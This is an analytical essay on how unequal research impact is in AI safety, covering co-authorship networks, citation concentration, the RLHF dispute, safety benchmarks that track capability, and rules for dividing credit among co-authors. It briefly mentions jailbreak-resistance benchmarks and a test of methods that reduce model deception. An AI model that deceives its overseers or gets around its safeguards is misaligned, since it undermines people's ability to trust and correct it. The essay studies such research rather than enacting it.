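In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model, rather than picking papers by hand, to find 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias. The two groups are about equal in size, and fewer than 10% of papers matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller then examined how many of the shortest chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected people.

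Roytburg and Miller say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88% of the chains, and the top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58%. To see how unusual this is, Roytburg and Miller compared the actual network with two kinds of randomized network.

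| Network | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same links, but "safety" and "ethics" labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired at random, each author keeping the same number | 38.3% | 77.0% |

With random links, the top 5% of authors still lie on 77% of the chains, so most of the concentration would appear in any network where a few people have many co-authors. The boundary between safety and ethics adds only about two percentage points for the top 5% and five for the top 1%.

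Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the share also falls to zero in both randomized networks, so this result does not show that the real network is unusually fragile. Researchers can also learn from each other's papers without being linked by a chain of co-authors.

### How many papers each author writes

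Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data, 4,564 had more than one paper and 78% had just one. Lotka's figure for chemists and physicists was about 60%. The difference does not show that AI safety is more unequal, because many authors had little time to write a second paper. The data cover less than six years, so they include many people at the start of their careers, and the number of papers was growing quickly.

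If the number of papers per author follows the general form of Lotka's law, that 78% implies an exponent of about 2.7. The top 1% of authors would then hold roughly 10% to 15% of all authorships, depending on how many papers the most prolific author can write. Each author's place on a paper counts as one authorship. This is a rough guess based on a single data point that covers safety and ethics together.

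*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) similarly measures concentration in that field, which covers threats such as pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. It started with 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", kept 1,105 and grouped these into ten clusters by shared references. In two clusters, on the field's foundations and on food security, a small group of authors wrote most of the documents. This was not true of the other eight, including the one on AI.

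That result is weak evidence about technical safety research, because a paper on interpretability need not mention existential risk. It does show how much concentration can vary between neighbouring topics. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger wrote the most documents, but the most prominent works, measured by citations and a relevance score, were by Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković. Jehn and colleagues warn that the most prolific authors do not necessarily have the most impact.

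### Citations

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has the largest set of citation figures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. These articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

ETO's *AI safety* has country tables covering 2019 to 2024 that let us estimate how unequal the citations are, which an average alone cannot show. For each leading country, the tables give the number of articles and their average citations, both for all articles and for those among the 10% most cited worldwide in their year. Multiplying the two gives the citation totals used in this table.

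| Country | Share of its articles in the most-cited 10% worldwide | Share of its citations that go to those articles |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9.6% | 50% |
| Germany | 10.2% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 12.7% | 63% |
| China | 13.5% | 65% |
| United States | 13.9% | 68% |

Close to 10% of the articles from Italy and from Germany are in the top group, so these countries' figures are the closest to a true top-10% share. Going by these figures, the most-cited 10% of safety articles get between 50% and 60% of the citations. The luck and ability factors that Sinatra and colleagues estimated for physicists imply that the top 10% of physics papers get about 42%. Some of this difference probably comes from age, because ETO's articles had between a year or two and several years to collect citations, while every physics paper had ten years. The share for the top 10% of authors could be higher or lower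 than the share for papers. Luck matters less over many papers, which lowers the authors' share, but authors also differ in how many papers they write, which raises it.

ETO deliberately defines safety broadly. By its count, the ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO's figures therefore describe a much larger population than the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted at safety organizations.

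In this population, no organization has a large share of the articles. Carnegie Mellon University has the most, with 646 of about 56,000, or just over 1%. Google has only 363, but they average almost 200 citations, so it has more citations in total than Carnegie Mellon. Almost 90% of Google's citations go to 119 articles.

Rankings like these also depend on how well a database records where authors work. In ETO's earlier data, 30% of safety articles had an American author and Google was among the top producers. In the newer data, that share is 21% and Google is seventh, although the two datasets have five of their six years in common. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation data and a new classification of research fields, which probably explain most of the change.

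*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five leading companies and six leading American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. It divided credit for each paper among institutions according to the number of authors. The companies accounted for 30% of all the generative AI papers but 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

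The companies' lead seems to remain after adjusting for topic. With that adjustment, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had up to a 9% chance of being among the 1% most cited, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. But they chose the eleven institutions because they were already prominent, so the figures cannot show what share of the whole field's citations these companies receive.

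A single paper can substantially change their citation totals. They report that their counts appear to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, and it would account for about 6% of all citations in a set equivalent to some 5,100 papers.

Smaller studies also find that a few papers get much of the attention. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* reports a total of 3,971 citations and a g-index of 46. The g-index is the largest number g for which the g most-cited papers have at least g² citations in total. The top 46 papers therefore have between 2,116 and 2,208 citations, or 53% to 56% of the total. They would be the top 10% of papers if the study covered 460, or the top 5% if it covered 920. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) looked at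 692 papers in five areas and found median citation counts between 2.5 and 13, with a handful of widely cited works in each area.

### What it would take to measure a top share

Much of the data needed to calculate a proper top share already exists. The list of 2,328 conference papers is public and links to each paper's page, so someone could add author names and citation counts from an open database. Data on preprints and reports would have to come from elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected details of safety papers from some individual authors and 35 labs, including groups such as METR and Redwood Research that the conference count covers poorly.

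Anyone ranking authors would have to decide how to divide credit for joint papers. The 200 hand-picked papers average at least nine authors each, so if every author got full credit, a few famous papers with long author lists could fill the top of the ranking.

The papers' age is harder to adjust for. Three quarters of the conference papers are from 2025 or 2026, and comparing their citations with those of a 2019 paper would mostly measure how long each has been available. Counting only the citations each paper gets in its first two years would solve this, but only 585 of the papers are old enough, so one very widely cited paper could noticeably change the top 1%'s share.

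## Whether citations and attention track reductions in AI risk

Most measurements of heavy tails in research count citations, but AI safety research exists to reduce risk. A paper reduces risk only if its result is correct, someone who builds or governs AI notices it, they adopt it, and it works against a failure that would otherwise have occurred. If, for example, half of all papers are correct, a tenth of those reach the right person, a fifth of those are adopted, and half of the adopted methods work, then only one paper in 200 reduces risk, even if all of them were equally promising at the start.

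Citations are strongest as evidence that other researchers have noticed a paper, but those researchers are not necessarily the people who build or govern AI. Citations are weaker evidence that a result is correct or that anyone has adopted it, and almost no evidence that it prevents a real failure.

### What a citation records

In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 corresponding authors about 17,154 references in their papers from 2015. The references came mainly from 15 fields, none of them AI. Respondents rated how much each reference had influenced the research choices in their paper. About 54% of references had a minor influence or less, and about 18% had a major influence, meaning that they shaped a core part of the paper, such as its method, or inspired the whole project.

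Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect real influence. A reference with one citation had a 6% chance of being a major influence, compared with 16% for one with 1,000 citations and 21% for one with 10,000. Influence is therefore more concentrated than citations are. Based on the first and last figures, a paper's total influence rises roughly as its citations to the power of 1.13, so a paper with 25 times as many citations as another has about 38 times the influence. Among the physics papers behind the Q model, the top 10% received 42% of citations and would have about 47% of the influence. In many fields, though, differences in citations below about 100 had little effect on the chance of major influence, and most papers never get that many.

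Some of this influence may come from the citation count itself. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents each reference's citation count and rank before asking them to rate its quality. Respondents who didn't see these figures rated papers in the top half by citations 4.7 points higher, on a 0–100 scale, than papers in the bottom half. Seeing them lowered ratings of the bottom half by another 2.9 points and hardly changed those of the top half. Respondents also knew the contents of highly cited papers better and had usually found them earlier in their projects. A paper only slightly better than its rivals could therefore become much more influential.

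Of the five qualities that respondents rated, citations were least informative about validity, which differed between the two halves by only 3.1 points, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The true gap may be larger, because respondents had chosen to cite all these papers and probably avoided the worst ones.

### Company funding and machine-written bibliographies

Citations in AI research also vary with who funds the work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Papers with acknowledged company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Companies may fund better researchers, but they also pay for more computing power and release widely used tools. Researchers often cite the paper that introduced PyTorch,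 Meta's machine learning library, simply because they used the software.

Two of the study's other findings are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. They calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers, which favours small groups because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. They also call company-funded research insular, although it cited other company-funded papers only about two percentage points more than average, and both other groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly.

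Language models now help to choose references, which could make citations more concentrated. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang et al., 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model was given random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 on a single machine learning topic, and had to write a short piece citing at most ten of them. The models saw real titles and abstracts, but fake author names and no citation counts. Each model gave 23% to 30% of its citations to the tenth of papers it cited most, compared with 16% if it had chosen at random.

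Models from different companies preferred largely the same papers, so even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their choices were no more concentrated than random choices would be, but one person did 41 of them. The models may have recognized better papers or just preferred a certain style of abstract. Either way, a hundred citations chosen by language models may reflect one shared preference rather than a hundred independent judgements.

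### Influence that leaves no citation

Much safety work never enters the citation record, as the small number of conference papers on AI control suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of company-funded papers at their ten conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies are moving to other ways of publishing. For example, Meta released its report on the LLaMA model only as a preprint, and OpenAI published its GPT-4 report itself.

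Some influential arguments are even harder to trace. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a long, unreleased document that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote around 2018. The document argued that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. The history also treats Paul Christiano's blog posts as the main arguments that moved the field towards experiments on existing kinds of AI. Citation counts don't capture the influence of an unreleased document, or of a conversation in which a company researcher persuades a colleague to adopt a method.

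Citations also miss much of the influence on policy. An official who changes a draft rule after reading a report usually publishes nothing that cites it, so citations probably understate the impact of governance work compared with technical work. It is unclear whether counting all this hidden influence would make the tail heavier, because the missing work could include some of the field's most valuable contributions or be mostly routine.

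### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Some of the most widely cited safety work may have done harm. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers did much of the work of developing RLHF for language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Critics say it made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems.

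Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that more ambitious methods use the same components. He also thought that others would soon have developed RLHF, and that holding it back would only have led to faster progress later, once people realized what the models could do. He believed that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the underlying models had improved, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have worked almost as well.

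Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. *What just happened?* also points to OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. That finding is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but much weaker evidence of how much it sped up the arrival of advanced AI.

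Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of the effect were closer than their conclusions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT hadn't been released, and that his own work had brought it forward by a few days. That would put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. Habryka thought the new money was several times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. Their main disagreements are about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, how harmful the extra investment was, and how much RLHF helped later safety work.

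If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, its inventors deserve less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making it safer. In response to a similar objection, Christiano said that doing something sooner still matters.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that alignment research should be ruled out if it might also advance capabilities. Their answers reflect what the field considers acceptable, but they don't establish whether RLHF did more good than harm. Citations don't establish this either, since OpenAI's widely cited RLHF paper on training models to follow instructions would have just as many citations if its overall effect were harmful.

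### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Tests of AI models might show whether a method works, even if citations can't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks into one score, then correlated it with the models' safety scores. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Here, a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer.

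| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
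| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A developer can therefore improve its scores on the first three benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such improvements as progress on safety. They also describe "safety by association", which means counting a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. But a high correlation doesn't prove that a method is useless, since a method that raises the score of one fixed model may still make it safer. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important.

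Later work supports the warning but qualifies it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it reasons poorly rather than because it is biased. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

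Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognizing that harmless behaviour is harmless. The first test scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to finish. On the second test's official measure, a program that labels everything "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models scored.

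### How an imperfect measure changes the tail

A poor proxy can make impact look more concentrated than it is, or less, or give the credit to the wrong people. Suppose that impact and citations are both log-normal, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their logarithms. The top 1% by citations then hold this share of the true impact:

share of impact = Φ(ρσ − 2.33)

Here σ is the spread of impact. The derivation is the same as for top shares, except that weighting people by their impact shifts the distribution of log citations up by only ρσ standard deviations. The table shows three invented cases.

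| Case | σ of impact | σ of citations | ρ | Top 1% by citations: share of citations | Top 1% by impact: share of impact | Top 1% by citations: share of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck adds to the spread of citations | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 18% | 9% | 5% |
| Citations rise slowly with impact | 2 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 11% | 37% | 30% |
| Both equally unequal, loosely related | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 37% | 37% | 9% |

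In the first case, citations make the tail look twice as heavy as it is. In the second, they make it look much lighter, because a hundredfold difference in impact produces only about a tenfold difference in citations. In the third, they give the correct share for the top 1%, but a funder who backed the most-cited 1% would get only 9% of the impact instead of 37%. Citations can therefore match the shape of the impact distribution without showing whom to fund. Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety.

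Log-normal and Pareto distributions have no negative values, so none of this applies if some work does harm. Suppose that in a field of 100 projects, the best one produces 20 units of good, 79 others produce one unit each, and the remaining 20 do four units of harm each. The total is 20 + 79 − 80 = 19 units, so the best project accounts for about 105% of it. Its share of the good done by the helpful projects is about 20%. Adding up the good and the harm separately avoids shares above 100%. The difference in value between two projects also makes sense when some values are negative, and it is the more useful number for a funder choosing between them.

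### Alternatives to citations

Experts can consider what citations miss, such as unpublished work and possible harm. But reviewers often disagree even about research proposals, and well-informed people disagree about whether a result as famous as RLHF helped at all. Experts also know who wrote a paper and how well known it is, so its fame affects their scores. Asking them separately about correctness, adoption and harm would at least show where they disagree.

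LessWrong holds a yearly review of older posts, when people have more evidence about their worth, to find those with lasting value, and features about 50 of them. Christiano's defence of RLHF, from early 2023, was not eligible until the end of 2024. The delay corrects for short-lived excitement, but the voters belong to the same community that made the posts popular, and the review covers only work posted on the forum.

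Adoption by developers is a closer proxy for reduced risk, because a method that nobody uses can't make a model safer. But almost every major developer adopted RLHF, and people still disagree about its overall effect. Anthropic has measured more directly whether methods work, scoring them by how far they close the gap between a model's current safety score and a perfect one, while also checking that the model stays capable. It took the method that reduced deception most and tested it on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit with longer conversations. Tests like these are better evidence of reduced risk than citations are, but they work only for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

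Citation counts are still useful because they are public, easy to collect and check, and cover thousands of people whom no panel could review. They are also related to expert recognition, since Abel Prize winners are heavily over-represented among the most-cited scientists. They are most useful for comparing people who work on the same topic and have published many papers over the same period. If one such person averages ten times as many citations as another, other researchers probably build more on that person's work. A difference between 20 and 40 citations on two single papers means very little.

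## Team size, co-authorship and individual credit

Researchers do most of their work jointly, so any claim about how unequal their impact is depends on a rule for dividing the credit. Ranking papers doesn't require such a rule, but when people are ranked, the choice of rule affects both who looks like a star scientist and how heavy the tail appears to be.

### One paper under three counting rules

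Suppose a paper has 40 authors and 1,000 citations. Full counting gives every author all 1,000, so the paper adds 40,000 citations to their combined records. Equal fractional counting gives each author 25. In many fields the first author does most of the work and the last author leads the group, so a third rule might give each of those two a quarter of the credit and divide the rest among the other 38. The table compares these authors with someone who wrote a paper alone.

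| Author | Full counting | Equal fractional counting | First-and-last weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author of the 40-author paper | 1,000 | 25 | 250 |
| Any other author of that paper | 1,000 | 25 | 13 |
| Sole author of a paper with 200 citations | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Under full counting, each of the 40 authors appears five times as influential as the sole author. Under equal fractional counting, the sole author appears eight times as influential as each of the 40. With first-and-last weighting, the first and last authors score slightly higher than the sole author, and the other 38 score far lower.

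The counting method also changes the share of credit held by the top 10% of people. In a hypothetical field of 100 people, 40 are these authors and the other 60 have each written one solo paper with 20 citations. The top 10% hold 24% of the credit under full counting, 11% under equal fractional counting and 30% under first-and-last weighting.

Rules that favour certain author positions also differ. *An Absolute Index (Ab-index) to Measure a Researcher's Useful Contributions and Productivity* proposes equal credit for the first and corresponding authors, with the others' credit falling in equal steps. If those two have a weight of 39 each and the others have weights from 38 down to 1, the first author of the 40-author paper gets 48 citations instead of 250. *Author Credit for Transdisciplinary Collaboration* mentions 15 earlier schemes and notes that no rule is universally accepted.

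Full counting, which gives every co-author full credit for a paper, has become a worse guide to scientists' reputations as teams have grown. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) compared citation measures with awards for the 1,000 most-cited researchers in each of four fields, including computer science. A person's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each, and it normally uses full counting. Among physicists, the rank correlation between h-index and awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to zero in 2019, as members of huge collaborations filled the list. By 2019, their papers had 952 co-authors on average.

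A physicist with 300 papers, each with 3,000 authors and 3,000 citations, has an h-index of 300. Dividing each paper's citations by its number of authors lowers the index to 1. Across the four fields, this fractional version had an average correlation of 0.32 with awards in 2019, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary one. The ordinary index's correlation with awards also declined among people with at most 100 co-authors per paper, so huge collaborations were not the only cause. But awards mostly go to individuals, so a measure that correlates with them may simply reflect the award committees' view of who deserves credit.

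### Why teams have grown

In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams also received more citations than papers by single authors, and this advantage grew over time.

The usual explanation is the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that people respond by training for longer and specializing more narrowly, so they need collaborators who have the knowledge they lack. Among inventors, he found that age at first invention, specialization and team size had all increased.

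This explanation fits AI safety only partly. The field is young, and a newcomer can catch up with current research on some topics within months. Its largest teams are at AI companies, where training and testing a model takes many people even if one person could understand all the steps.

### Whether small teams are more disruptive

Large teams may also do a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used the disruption index:

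D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 5 cite both and 85 cite only its references, D is 0.05. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that later papers cite the paper but not the work it built on.

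An important paper can have a low score. Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a new model of how complex systems organize themselves and scores 0.86. The other reported producing a state of matter that Bose and Einstein had predicted decades earlier, and it scores −0.58, although the work won a Nobel Prize.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the 5% most disruptive, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Ten-author papers, however, were 50% more likely than average to be among the 5% most cited. Wu and colleagues also found the decline when they compared papers that the same person wrote in teams of different sizes. The finding is weakest in engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI safety. They were the consistent exceptions to the decline, and their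 researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database left out.

Some of the pattern may come from the index itself. Large teams cite more references, which gives later authors more chances to cite one of them and so raises j and k. Reference lists and the number of papers have also grown over the decades. This trend, called citation inflation, lowered scores while teams were growing. After adjusting for it, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that disruption rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between two authors and 25. They add that Wu and colleagues' use of percentiles makes small differences look large, because most scores are very close to zero.

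Lin, Li and Wu (2025), who include one of the original authors, replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues' five-year citation window is too short. They reproduced the positive result with that window, but it turned negative with windows of ten years or more. They argue that small teams' papers take longer to attract citations.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis in 320 ways to see which choices mattered. Larger teams had significantly lower scores in 69% of all versions and in 58 of the 60 that Leibel and Bornmann considered equally plausible. But even the largest effect among those 60 was less than 2% of a standard deviation for each additional team member.

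The newest study, Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from team papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single authors, and disruption then rose with team size. Leibel and Bornmann point out that adjustments of this kind may be a problem, because a radically new idea may have few predecessors to cite, so a short reference list could be part of how small teams disrupt.

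Huang and Xie also built a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. The index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguished award-winning papers from others far better than the standard index did. But it also tends to rise with citations. For example, if a reference has 100 citations and 5% of the papers that cite a newer paper also cite that reference, the newer paper scores 0.15 if it has 20 citations and 0.86 if it has 1,000. Award-winning papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations, which could explain part of both results.

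Database errors can also distort the scores. If a database wrongly lists no references for a paper, j and k are zero, and the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked a random sample of papers listed without references and found that 93% did have them. They were criticizing the separate claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive, and *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) reports in response that the decline remains when these papers are excluded. These errors can't account for all of the team-size result, because Lin and colleagues excluded papers with fewer than five references and still found it.

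The studies find effects of team size in different directions, but most of the careful estimates are small. AI safety funders therefore have little reason to prefer either small or large teams.

### Estimating one person's contribution from several teams

People who work in several teams provide better evidence than author lists do, because their results with different colleagues can be compared. Ahmadpoor and Jones used this in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), which covers 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person an index, a, and modelled the citations to a team's work as

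team result = β × [(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + ... + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

The factor β depends on the team's size, n, and allows teams to do better or worse than people working alone. A high exponent ρ gives more weight to the index of the strongest member, and a low ρ to that of the weakest. At ρ = 1 the bracket is an ordinary average, and at ρ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which is n divided by the sum of 1/a for all members.

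Ignoring β, suppose Alice's papers average 20 citations when she works alone and 13.3 when she works with Bob. Bob's index would be 6.7 with an ordinary average and 10 with a harmonic average. Because the indices depend on the type of average, Ahmadpoor and Jones had to estimate the exponent together with everyone's index, using the whole network of collaborators.

"Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention" (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) found that teams had a substantial citation advantage over individuals working alone, but that it shrank as the differences between members' individual citation impact grew. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' individual impact, so the less-cited members predicted it better than the more-cited ones did.

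This greatly limits what one star can add to an average team. If someone with an index of 100 joins four colleagues with an index of 10, the harmonic average is 5/(0.01 + 0.4) = 12.2, only 22% more than if all five had an index of 10. An ordinary average would be 28. Even an infinitely good star could raise the harmonic average only to 12.5. Putting stars together works much better. A pair who both have an index of 100 and a pair who both have an index of 10 produce 110 in total, while two mixed pairs produce 36. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that people in every field tend to work with others whose index is similar to their own.

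Raw citation counts can also rank people in the wrong order. In the same model, someone with an index of 10 who works with four people at 100 averages 36 citations per paper, three times as many as the star with four average colleagues. The Q model has no term for co-authors, so a permanent collaborator's contribution would look like part of a scientist's Q, and the contributions of changing collaborators like luck.

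However, these people were not randomly assigned to teams. Stars may put less effort into projects with weaker colleagues, or use those projects to train students, and either would make the weaker member seem to matter more than they do. The result also concerns citations to science and patents in general, and nobody has repeated it for AI safety. Still, it gives employers a good reason not to assume that a star's record will carry over to a team of average colleagues. A star's contribution may also depend on the kind of result. *Two sides of the same coin*, a study of patents, associates star inventors with higher impact but lower novelty.

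### Credit as other researchers see it

In *Collective credit allocation in science* (2014), Shen and Barabási inferred each author's credit for a joint paper from the other papers that researchers cite alongside it. Each of these papers adds to the credit of any of the joint paper's authors who also wrote it. Papers cited with the joint paper more often count for more.

For example, suppose ten papers cite a joint paper by Ana and Ben. Eight of them also cite one of Ana's solo papers, and six cite another of hers, but none cites anything else by Ben. The joint paper counts for ten points, which Ana and Ben share equally. Ana then has 5 + 8 + 6 = 19 points and Ben has 5, so Ana gets 79% of the credit.

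The method identified the authors who received the credit for Nobel-winning discoveries, wherever their names stood in the author list. This shows that it captures how the scientific community assigns credit, as Shen and Barabási intended. But Ana would get 79% of the credit for the joint paper even if Ben had done all the work, so the method passes on any advantage an established name has. Ahmadpoor and Jones's index is more useful to an employer because it is based on how teams perform with different members.

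### Who gets the credit in AI safety

Author lists in AI safety range from one person to whole companies. The safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's data average at least 3.9 authors, and the 200 prominent safety papers in the hand-picked co-authorship network average at least nine. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people. If it received 1,000 citations, equal fractional counting would give each person less than a third of a citation.

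An author's credit for a paper can depend heavily on the counting rule. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions has 20 authors and about 13,000 citations. Each author gets all 13,000 under full counting and 650 under equal fractional counting. The first-and-last weighting used above would give 3,250 to the first author and about 360 to Paul Christiano, who is 18th on the list. But Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced much of the method. A rule based on positions in one author list doesn't count this earlier contribution, although Shen and Barabási's method might.

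Credit is also hard to assign for fellowship papers, where a fellow usually does most of the daily work and a mentor often suggests the question and judges which results are worth pursuing. Suppose a mentor supervises eight fellows, each of whom writes one paper with four authors and 50 citations. Under full counting, the mentor has 400 citations and each fellow has 50. Under equal fractional counting, they have 100 and 12.5. The mentor has eight times as many citations as each fellow under both methods, because the mentor is on eight times as many papers. That difference could reflect exceptional research taste or just the number of fellows the mentor took on.

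Comparing how fellows do with different mentors could help separate these explanations. But most authors in Roytburg and Miller's data have only one paper, and a single joint paper isn't enough to estimate how much each author contributed.

Engineers and managers can be almost invisible in these records. An engineer who builds a reliable system for running experiments may speed up every project in a group, but appear only in the middle of author lists or in the acknowledgments. A manager who hires well, or stops a bad project early, may not appear at all. First-and-last weighting gives engineers and managers like these very little credit. This makes impact look too concentrated if their contributions are spread across many people, and misses some of the field's most impactful people if a few engineers or managers make an unusual difference.

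### Whether impact belongs to individuals at all

A more basic objection is that joint results can't be divided among individuals. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, a 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every achievement depends on people who made it possible, people who influenced those responsible and people who carried the work further. A polio vaccine, for example, does little good until others make it, distribute it and agree to take it. If its inventors shared the credit with all these people, they might no longer be far ahead of everyone else. Large differences between individuals would then result from how credit is assigned. The essay also warns that belief in such differences may lead people to undervalue supporting work and neglect ordinary honesty.

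Sharing credit more widely doesn't always reduce inequality. Suppose one researcher has 100 units of impact and another has 1. If 90% of each person's credit goes to parents, teachers and others outside the field, they are left with 10 and 0.1, and the ratio is still 100 to one. The ratio falls only if credit moves from the first researcher to the second. If half of the first researcher's impact depended on the second, they would have 50 and 51. The objection is therefore strongest for colleagues who rely heavily on each other.

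Several readers replied that people making a decision need to know what would happen with and without a person or an action. One asked about two people in otherwise similar positions who give $100,000 and $1,000 a year to the same effective charities. The essay's author agreed that the first has 100 times the impact, even though both depend on many other people. Another noted that if your action decides whether a project succeeds, the whole difference between success and failure matters to your choice, even if you deserve little of the praise. But if someone else would have stepped in, the right comparison is with what that person would have achieved.

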